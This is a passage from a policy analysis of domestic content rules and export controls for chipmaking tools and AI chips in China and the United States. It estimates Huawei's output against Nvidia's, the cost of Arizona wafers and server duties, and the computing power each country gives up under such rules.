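The report relies on three unnamed people, and China's industry ministry did not respond to questions. The rule probably exists, since the sources described a specific procedure and the government has pursued the same goal for a decade. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a programme from 2014 and 2015 that aimed to make 70 per cent of the country's chip supply domestic by the end of 2025. The sources' views on how well the rule works deserve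 less trust, because outsiders can't check them and people in the industry may benefit from praising the rule.

Reuters did not say whether the 50 per cent refers to the number of machines or to the money spent on them, and the two measures give quite different shares. Chinese tools made up about 23 per cent of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment in 2025 but 35 per cent of the machines in their plants, according to figures from the Chinese research firm JW Insights reported in Korean in 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures describe the same machines, a Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as a foreign one on average, probably because Chinese firms make more of the simpler types. A plant with equal numbers of each would then spend about 36 per cent of its equipment budget on Chinese machines.

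The 35 per cent figure, up from 25 per cent in 2024, probably counts only the machines that Chinese plants installed during 2025. 이 describes it as a share of all the machines already in the plants. But even if half of the machines added in 2025 wereChinese, that share could have risen so far only if the plants had increased their total number of machines by two thirds in one year.

### Sales and market share by tool

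*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an analysis by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the best public breakdown of Chinese firms' shares of the world market by type of tool. China bought about 40 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, and Chinese toolmakers sell nearly everything at home, so dividing their world share by 0.4 gives a rough estimate of their share of the Chinese market.

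| Tool | What it does | Chinese share of world market, 2025 | Rough share of Chinese market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarisation | Polishes the wafer flat between layers | 12.6% | 32% |
| Etch and clean | Removes material and residue | 10.2% | 26% |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | 9.8% | 25% |
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In a single year, Chinese firms gained 2.4 percentage points of the world market in deposition tools and 2.8 points in ion implanters, which embed atoms in silicon to change how it conducts electricity. They lost share in every major category of tools for assembling, testing and packaging chips.

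Chinese firms' shares of fabrication tool sales are still far below 50 per cent. If lithography takes about a fifth of a plant's equipment budget and all of it is foreign, the plant must buy 62.5 per cent of its other equipment from Chinese makers to reach half by value (50 ÷ 80). That is at least double Chinese firms' share of sales in most categories in 2025. Officials must therefore be counting machines instead of their value, granting many exemptions, or approving plants that will make only older chips.

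Some firms are aiming higher. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, reports that YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, still depends on foreign tools for its advanced products but aims for 70% of its tools to be Chinese-made. YMTC is a special case, however. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022, so it had to look for Chinese suppliers three years before Reuters reported the rule.

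Sales by Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly, but the growth began before the rule could have had much effect. In the first half of 2025, revenue rose by 30 per cent at Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, and by 44 per cent at its smaller rival AMEC. A year later, nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers reported growth of 13.9 to 49.1 per cent, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). The growth shows no obvious jump, but it may be too early to see one because toolmakers often book a sale several quarters after the order.

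Profits have been weaker than sales. Hsiao found that gross margins mostly did not rise with revenue, and that the two largest profit increases owed a lot to items unrelated to selling equipment. An industry official told Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* that dozens of Chinese firms make tools for every step, with few differences between their products. With so many domestic suppliers, a content rule gives none of them much power to charge a markup, so protection probably costs chipmakers less than it cost Brazilian computer buyers. Too many small suppliers can also slow learning, because each has less output to learn from.

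The rule may help the better toolmakers learn by getting them customers. Some problems appear only in volume production, and a toolmaker can't fix them unless a chipmaker uses its tools. A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese plants such as SMIC's had preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". Naura is now testing its etching tools on a SMIC line that makes 7-nanometre chips, after using them successfully at 14 nanometres. One source credited the 50 per cent rule with speeding up Naura's progress in etching, but the former employee said SMIC's attitude changed with the American restrictions of 2023.

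### Lithography

The 50 per cent rule can't do much about lithography, because Chinese chipmakers have almost no domestic machines to buy. ASML has never sold an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and the Dutch government restricts exports of the company's best immersion machines, an older type. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure adds steps that can introduce defects, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work.

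Chinese state-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was worth about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, so most were probably for parts, research equipment or simple machines. One advanced immersion machine from ASML costs roughly $80 million, so the money spent on all 421 orders would buy one or two of them.

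Reuters also reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine. It could generate the light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One prototype is also far from a fleet of reliable machines, and until Chinese firms can make such a fleet, a plant with 80 per cent Chinese equipment could still have to stop if it lost access to ASML's spare parts and service.

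### Orders to buy Chinese AI chips

The orders on AI chips became stricter in 2025. In August, officials told data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. In September, regulators barred the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). The ban included the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls.

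By November, new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, two unnamed people told Reuters (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Data-centre projects in China have attracted $100 billion of state funding since 2021, but it is unclear how many the order affected.

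In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a better chip than any the United States had allowed since 2023. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that two months later, a US export enforcement official told Congress Nvidia had not sold any there. In July 2026 China was planning to let leading AI companies apply for a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of AI training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

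By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies were already training models in South-East Asian data centres full of Nvidia chips. An order that covers only data centres in China can therefore push computing abroad, much as a strict content rule for cars can push assembly out of North America.

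The most reliable figure comes from Nvidia's own accounts. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China, and it has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. These sales made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported that quarter.

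Chinese companies still want more chips than domestic suppliers can deliver. ByteDance sought about a million units of the RTX PRO 5500, a chip Nvidia designed for professional computers, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). China's industry ministry had asked companies to submit their purchase plans for it. ByteDance's interest in so many workstation chips suggests that it can't get enough good AI chips.

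### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese output differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC later estimated that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI cards in China in 2025. All Chinese suppliers together shipped 1.65 million, out of roughly 4 million shipped in the country.

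Stockpiles could explain much of the difference. Huawei used intermediaries to obtain more than two million processor dies from TSMC, according to a 2025 CSIS report, and it bought large quantities of Korean high-bandwidth memory before the United States banned such sales in December 2024. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C. A chip can therefore count as Chinese under the data-centre order even if it contains Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. If its costs were divided in the same proportions as those of Nvidia's B200, those parts would make up about 60 per cent of its manufacturing cost.

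As the stockpiles run down, output depends on SMIC's yield and on Chinese memory. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's AI processors worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. At the 60 per cent yield Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's B200 dies, SMIC would need a third fewer wafers to make the same number of good dies. The 40 per cent figure came from unnamed people and is old, so the yield today could be considerably better.

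Memory looks like the tighter limit. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for about 250,000 910C chips at eight stacks each. By late November 2026 no Chinese memory maker was producing such stacks in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships chips with memory it calls its own but has not named the manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell how much of it there is or whether the supply is secure.

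At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The admission is more credible than the roadmap, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own shortages.

### Performance against Nvidia

The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's on total processing performance and memory bandwidth, the two measures that determine which chips the US duty covers. The 950 series figures are those Huawei announced in 2025, and the chips it ships may differ.

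| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | About 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | About 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (due late 2026) | About 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | About 36,000 | 8,000 |

The 910C has about a third of the B200's processing performance. Huawei's newer chips are weaker than the 910C on this measure, though they are more efficient at handling the short number formats that many AI models now use. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after the B200's.

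Huawei makes up part of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but it uses around four times as much electricity, according to SemiAnalysis. China has plenty of power, but the system also needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of them.

By a rough calculation, Huawei's planned output of AI chips for 2026 is about 3 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by processing performance. Reuters reported in March 2026, from unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR that year, which would together match about 167,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If only half of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue came from chips at the B200's price, Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 1.5 million B200s in three months, an annual rate of about 6 million.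 The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had forecast 4 per cent for 2026 in a paper arguing for export controls. Other Chinese makers might double the Chinese total, but it would still be small.

### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips have done better at running finished AI models than at training new ones. A company can run a model on a few chips and move the work to another if one fails. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so a single failure can interrupt all of them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Less reliable chips or slower connections between them can make training impractical even when each chip is fast enough.

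DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, apparently ran into this problem. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the model, and postponed the launch. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections and weak software. The companies did not confirm this account, but it fits the difficulty of training and DeepSeek's later choices.

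DeepSeek has since put much more work into running its models on Chinese chips. Its September 2025 release worked on Huawei's and Cambricon's chips from the first day. Its V4 preview of April 2026 also supported Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price of the larger version once Huawei's new systems shipped in volume. That is good evidence that the chips are useful and in short supply. In February 2026, a senior US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow it to buy. The official offered no public proof and had an interest in showing that Chinese firms evade the controls.

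Other companies have trained models on Huawei chips. In a 2025 paper, Huawei reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. Meta reported about 40 per cent for Llama 3 on Nvidia chips, but Llama 3 has a simpler design to train, so the gap between the chips is probably smaller than the gap between those figures. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Ascend chips. These are companies' claims about their own work, and Huawei sells the chips. They show that training is possible, but give little information about how much extra time and engineering it takes.

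Zhipu and Huawei are also on the US trade blacklist, so neither can legally buy Nvidia's chips. Some of the companies with the most experience of training on Chinese hardware therefore have no alternative to it.

### Content rules or export controls?

On one reading, Washington deserves most of the credit for Chinese chipmakers' switch to domestic tools. By CSIS's count, China spent about $150 billion of public money on its chip industry after 2014, but its chipmakers kept buying foreign tools until the United States threatened their supply. A chipmaker that fears losing American machines or spare parts has good reason to buy Chinese ones, with or without an order from Beijing. Naura developed replacement parts for machines that the American company Lam Research could no longer service. The Decoder, a technology news site, similarly describes U.S. export controls as feeding a domestic boom.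 A worldwide shortage of chipmaking tools in 2026 has also pushed buyers toward Chinese tools, according to 이.

The other reading emphasises Beijing's orders. The controls don't cover most tools for making older chips, yet chipmakers were choosing Chinese suppliers even where foreign ones remained available, which Reuters attributes to the 50 per cent rule. Chinese toolmakers were also improving, as battery makers were when the whitelist was introduced, so a rule may have been enough to shift orders to them. Subsidies complicate both readings, since the latest phase of China's national chip fund alone has 344 billion yuan ($49 billion).

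The 50 per cent rule's separate effect would be easiest to see in tools that export controls don't cover. If Chinese suppliers gained share in those tools faster after 2025 than before, and faster in Chinese-owned plants than in the Chinese plants of Samsung or SK Hynix, the rule would be the most likely cause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. On the evidence so far, export controls probably started the shift to Chinese equipment, and the rule extended it to tools that chipmakers could still buy abroad.

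The H200 offers a better test for AI chips, because for several months the United States allowed its sale to China while Beijing limited purchases. ByteDance and Tencent could have bought 200,000 between them under American rules, but had about 20,000 on the mainland by August. Beijing's limits probably explain most of that gap, though American licence terms and the 25 per cent duty on chips passing through the United States may also have held back orders. This test does not cover Nvidia's best chips, because Washington bans their sale to China whatever Beijing decides.

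Market share is a misleading way to judge either policy. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that some analysts expect domestic firms to supply 90 per cent of China's AI chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 chips, 40 of them domestic, and then lose legal access to foreign ones. If domestic makers raise output to 45 and smugglers bring in five, the domestic share rises from 40 to 90 per cent while the country's supply of chips halves.

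By December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to four unnamed people cited by Reuters in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). They gave new American restrictions as the reason. Beijing had begun letting the same companies buy Nvidia chips again a few months earlier.

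## What the evidence predicts for control of AI computing power

China's orders push its AI companies towards slower and scarcer chips, and a broad American tariff could push American companies towards chips made in Arizona. Neither policy has been in place long enough to measure its full effect. Any forecast therefore has to rely on studies of cars, solar panels and ships, and its reliability depends partly on how closely AI chips resemble those products.

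### Where AI chips differ from cars, panels and ships

Buyers of AI chips react much less to price than car buyers do. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 117 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Quoted prices for Huawei's 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, and Huawei still could not meet demand. A content rule that makes chips more expensive should therefore cut sales very little for now. That could change if buyers run short of cash, because a company with a fixed budget buys about 1 per cent fewer chips for each 1 per cent increase in price. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

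There are also far fewer suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* reports the TechInsights cost estimate in its title and a rumour that TSMC charges 30 per cent more for American chips. If the rumour is right, most of the extra that customers pay is markup, as the theory predicts when a rule or a tariff threat favours a lone domestic supplier.

The supply of AI chips is concentrated at particular production steps. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. A country with an eighth of the world's advanced logic capacity could in principle make every AI die those companies need, but it would still have to import packaging and memory, the two inputs that limited output.

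AI chips are replaced quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold 226,000 of its A100 chips in the second quarter of 2022 and 15,000 in the last quarter of 2023, by which time the H100 had replaced it. A chip plant that is five years late has missed two generations of chips, whereas a shipyard that late still has a market because a tanker design can stay in production for decades.

Unit costs fall by about 22 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output in chip foundries, compared with 9 per cent in batteries. Researchers could detect no such learning in shipbuilding. But a foundry has to repeat much of that learning for each new process. TSMC's older plant in Washington state took four years to stabilise, and its margin on identical products stayed 20 to 25 per cent below Taiwan's, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The first Arizona fab matched Taiwanese yields far sooner,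 so the older plant may be a poor guide. Even so, four years is longer than the roughly two years between Nvidia's chip generations.

Fixed costs are also much higher. TSMC's finance chief told CNBC that building a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to the research firm TrendForce. That leaves out the machines, so the gap in total cost is much smaller. A fab also needs a very large market. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 5.9 million chips, which would take about 27,000 wafers a month if all the chips used dies like the B200's. A country that bought a twentieth of those chips would need under 1,400 wafers a month, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the plant that TSMC first planned for Arizona. A content rule in such a country would have the same problem as Ontario's solar rule, too little demand to fill a single factory. Only the United States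 and China clearly buy enough chips.

Two findings about cars apply to AI chips with little change. Firms choose whether to comply with a content rule or pay for not complying, and they tend to move the easiest step first. The findings on prices apply least, because a content rule for AI chips is more likely to cause delays and a shortage of computing power than higher prices.

### Cost: a wafer premium is small, a duty on servers is not

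The low case assumes that American wafers carry the 10 per cent premium. The high case assumes that TSMC raises its price by 141 per cent, the full difference in production cost. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a comparable wafer costs TSMC $16,123 to make in the United States and $6,681 in Taiwan. Wccftech, a technology news site, attributes most of that gap to labour and to depreciation, which is heaviest when a plant is new. If TSMC passed on only the extra dollars, the price of a $17,000 wafer would rise by about 56 per cent.

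The processor dies for a B200 cost about $1,140, including those lost to packaging failures. A rack holds 72 chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), a news report on an analysis by the broker Bernstein, puts the cost of a data centre at $5.9 million per rack, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is buildings, power and cooling.

| | Low case | High case |
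|---|---|---|
| Premium on American wafers | 10% | 141% |
| Extra cost of one B200 | $114 | $1,600 |
| As a share of the chip's $35,000 price | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Extra cost of a 72-chip rack | $8,200 | $115,000 |
| Increase in the cost of the data centre | 0.1% | 2% |
| Increase from a 25% duty on the whole server | 14% | 17% |

The low figure for the duty is a quarter of Bernstein's $3.4 million. The high figure uses the manufacturer Foxconn's numbers for data centres with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives as up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of hardware in a $44 billion data centre also gives 17 per cent. The price of a Rubin rack is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* cites $7.8 million from Morgan Stanley, which would lower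 the duty to about 15 per cent of Foxconn's total.

Even if every part of the chip, including memory and packaging, cost 141 per cent more, the data centre would cost about 11 per cent more, which is less than the duty adds. The duty adds more because it applies to the selling price. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit is about 29 per cent of a data centre's cost, so roughly half of a duty on the server would be levied on an American company's gross profit.

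The duty comes to about $11,800 per chip, and American dies cost at most $1,600 more. If using American dies were enough to earn relief from the duty, every designer would want them, and the limit would be how many could be made in Arizona.

### Delay: a late plant enters a much bigger market

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown that are not yet statistically significant.

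Suppose a government plans a plant to supply 20 per cent of the market when it opens, and the plant opens late with its planned capacity.

share on opening = planned share ÷ (yearly growth)^(years late)

If the market grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows 6.25-fold during a two-year delay, so a plant sized to supply 20 per cent of the market opens with 3.2 per cent. The harm from the delay depends on which chips the plant can make when it opens.

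| What grows | Growth per year | Market after two years | Share of a plant planned for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Nvidia chips (4.5 million in 2025, 5.9 million in 2026) | 1.3× | 1.7× | 12% |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 6.25× | 3.2% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 21× | 0.9% |

The first row is the low case, which applies if the plant opens making the newest chips, because then it only has to contend with growth in the number of chips. The second row applies if it opens with the process in its original plan. The third is an extreme high case, because the 4.6 is one year's growth in the capacity of all chips sold to date, and much of that growth comes from newer chips being unusually good at this kind of work.

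If the market grows 2.5-fold a year, each month of delay cuts a plant's planned share by about 7 per cent. The second Arizona fab is about a year late, which would cut a planned 20 per cent share to 8 per cent. The same calculation would be unreliable for Intel's Ohio fab, which is five to six years late, because the market is unlikely to grow this fast for that long.

A percentage rule makes the delay worse. If the law requires a fifth of all chips sold to be domestic and bars firms that fall short from selling, each domestic chip permits the sale of four foreign ones. A plant that could meet 3.2 per cent of demand would limit total sales to 16 per cent of demand. A government would not accept that and would grant waivers, as Beijing does for advanced production lines.

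TSMC may do better on its third fab. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company plans to move machines into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The second fab should start production about nine months after its machines arrive. At the same pace, the third would start in mid-2028, well ahead of the official "by 2030" target and less than three years behind Taiwan.

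### Capability: how much computing power a country gives up

Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. Its median estimate for 2026 is that Huawei makes 1.5 million chips worth 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia makes 5.9 million worth 23 million, about 25 times as much computing power. Most of that gap would exist without Beijing's orders to buy domestic chips, because Washington bans the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. The orders deprive China only of the chips its companies could have bought and didn't.

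The low case uses the 200,000 H200s that the United States cleared for ByteDance and Tencent, of which about 20,000 had reached the mainland by August. The other 180,000, counted as one H100 each, would have raised the total to 1.06 million, so China gave up 17 per cent of the computing power it could have had. That figure may be too high if the companies are using some of those chips abroad. The high case uses a Council on Foreign Relations paper that considered exports of three million H200s in 2026. As TrendForce reports, that would give China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make at home until at least 2028 or 2029. Without those imports, a country limited to Huawei's output would give up 77 per cent. The three million is hypothetical, and the paper argues against the exports. If other Chinese chipmakers together matched Huawei's output, the loss would be 9 per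 cent in the low case and 63 per cent in the high case.

An American rule would instead delay buyers' access to newer chips. Nvidia's Rubin needs a 3 nm process, so a rule that required American dies now would hold buyers to the Blackwell generation until the second Arizona fab opens in late 2027. A Rubin chip has 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a Blackwell chip has 8, so buyers would give up 64 per cent of the bandwidth per chip. Nvidia claims that Rubin also delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. If that is right, a site with limited power would give up 81 per cent of the performance it could get from Rubin.

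| Rule | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| China: Huawei chips instead of H200s, 2026 | 17% | 77% |
| United States: Arizona dies only, until late 2027 | 64% | 81% |

The American losses are temporary, and the estimate of them assumes that buyers could otherwise get as many Rubin chips as they wanted, which they can't yet. China's losses look more lasting. Under the same roadmaps, Huawei's output using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory stays around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects the gap to widen, with Huawei's output falling to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027 even if Huawei makes four million chips that year. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

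Spending more would close only part of the gap. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950DT, at an assumed $20,000, with Nvidia's B300, an upgraded Blackwell, at $40,000. The B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Running a finished model often depends on bandwidth, so a Chinese company that mostly runs models for users loses much less by using Huawei's chip than one that trains large models.

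A factor of 25 equals about three and a half years of growth at the current rate, close to the four years in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Chinese developers still have older Nvidia chips, rented computing abroad and each other's published methods, so losing chips does not cause an equal loss of capability, though nobody has measured how much capability is lost.

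### What foreign suppliers could still withhold

The foreign inputs a chip can still contain depend on the percentage of domestic content required. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63 per cent of what the four American designers spent on chip components, packaging 15 per cent, processor dies 13 per cent and everything else 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI. The table applies a domestic content rule to those costs and classifies each part by where it is made.

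| Rule | Smallest set of domestic parts that meets it | Foreign inputs left | Who could withhold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Memory | Dies, packaging, boards, and all the machines and materials below | TSMC and Taiwan, or anyone who blockades the island |
| 75% | Memory and dies | Packaging, boards, and the same machines and materials | The same |
| 100% | All parts | Lithography machines and their spare parts; other chipmaking tools; silicon wafers and photoresist | The Netherlands (ASML) and Japan |

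Everything TSMC plans to make in Arizona, plus the boards, would come to 38 per cent of the cost. No American company could meet a 50 per cent rule without domestic memory, because Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up at least 54 per cent of the cost. A rule based on the selling price would be too easy to meet, since Nvidia's margin alone would pass a 75 per cent test.

China faces the same problem one step earlier in the supply chain. A Chinese plant could meet a rule that 75 per cent of its equipment by value be domestic and still buy all its lithography machines from ASML, because they take only about a fifth of the equipment budget. Under a 100 per cent rule it would have to do without them, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is making in 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled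 foreign memory. A true 100 per cent rule on parts would cut the computing power of Huawei's output by more than 40 per cent, and three quarters of the remaining chips would have the slower kind of memory.

Sources disagree about whether memory is the only limit. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that a shortage of SMIC wafers would stop limiting Huawei by the end of that year. But Huxiu quotes Huawei executive Yu Chengdong as saying that China's advanced plants can't supply both Huawei's phones and its AI chips.

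A content share counts a dollar of memory the same as a dollar of lithography equipment, but a cutoff of each hurts at a different speed. A packaging line without memory stops as soon as its stock runs out. A plant that can't get new lithography machines can't expand, but it can keep producing until its existing machines need parts that only ASML makes.

### Made at home, located at home, owned by home firms

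Governments that want "control" of AI computing power may mean any of three things, and a content rule directly affects only one of them.

A country that makes chips can replace and add to its stock when trade stops. A country that hosts chips can cut their power, inspect them, tax them or seize them, whoever made them. Firms that own chips decide who uses them, subject to the laws of the country that hosts them. Making, hosting and owning are often split between countries. Chinese companies that train models in South-East Asian data centres, for instance, use chips that were not made or located in China. Most American data centres are full of chips that American firms own and Taiwanese plants made.

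Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns AI chips, and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. A government that counted only the chips its AI companies owned would miss most of the chips they depend on.

For the first year or two of a crisis, the location of chips probably matters most, because chips already in a data centre keep working when imports stop. But the world's stock of AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that rate, after two years without new chips, a country that had been keeping pace would have about 15 per cent of the computing power it had expected. Domestic production therefore matters more the longer the cutoff lasts, but a domestic content rule that raises the cost of building data centres at home increases production partly by reducing the computing power located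 there.

### Stockpiles, allies and subsidies

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the American ban of December 2024, enough for one to two million Huawei chips, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. That gave China about two years, roughly the time a new memory plant takes to start producing when things go well. For the United States, a year's supply of memory at 2025 prices and volumes would cost about $30 billion, not far short of all the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants. It would also be hard to buy while the makers are sold out, and it could become outdated because each generation of chips tends to need a newer kind of memory. Storing finished chips makes less sense, because they lose their value within a few years whether or not anyone uses them, so a government would do better to use them.

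Producing AI chips with allies is cheaper than doing everything at home. No country can make an AI chip alone, but the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together can, and the evidence that foundries learn from each other across borders suggests these countries lose little by dividing the work. The group's weak point is its reliance on Taiwan for dies and packaging. A rule that counted Korean and Japanese content as domestic, as the North American car rules count Mexican parts, would push production away from Taiwan without requiring all of it to move to Arizona. It would leave the partners with some leverage, and it would be hard to combine with tariffs on them.

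Subsidies can cover the extra cost of American dies directly. For all 5.9 million Nvidia chips, this would take between $0.7 billion and $9.5 billion a year at the B200's costs. A 25 per cent duty on US imports of processing units would cost buyers about $72 billion a year for a similar result. However, the duty would raise revenue, while Congress would have to appropriate money for the subsidy.

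Content rules do have an advantage where a domestic product is good enough but nobody will try it. Intel had grants but still lacked customers for its Ohio site. Naura got its tools onto SMIC's production lines once SMIC had a reason to test them. Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips find the faults in its software, and DeepSeek has published tools that let the same code run on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. A subsidy to the producer creates that kind of feedback only if it comes with orders.

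### Paying for insurance

The argument for accepting high costs is that they pay for insurance against a war, a blockade or a supplier's government cutting off exports. It doesn't depend on the domestic industry ever becoming competitive.

Nvidia's latest quarter implies about $430 billion of data-centre revenue a year. At the gross margin of about 70 per cent that Bernstein uses, a year without chips would cost Nvidia roughly $300 billion in gross profit, and its customers would lose whatever the chips were worth to them above the price. Making every part of those chips at a premium of 10 per cent would add $4 billion a year to costs, and a premium of 141 per cent would add $53 billion. The extra cost is worth paying if the annual chance of a year-long cutoff is above about 1 per cent at the lower premium, or 18 per cent at the higher one. A two-year cutoff would halve both thresholds, and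 counting losses to customers or the military would lower them further.

These numbers overstate the policy's value in one respect, because they assume that a complete domestic supply chain already exists. If one part is missing, the policy provides no insurance unless the country has stockpiled enough of that part. Insuring every part for a tenth of supply would protect the most important users at a tenth of the cost, and would be worth more than insuring all of the dies and none of the memory.

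Chip designers stand to lose a lot in a blockade, and some insure against one by paying extra for Arizona wafers. But a designer that kept producing through a blockade would probably face price limits or orders to serve the military first, so it can't count on the profits that would justify the expense. That is a reason to spend public money on domestic plants, and it applies equally to stockpiles and allied plants.

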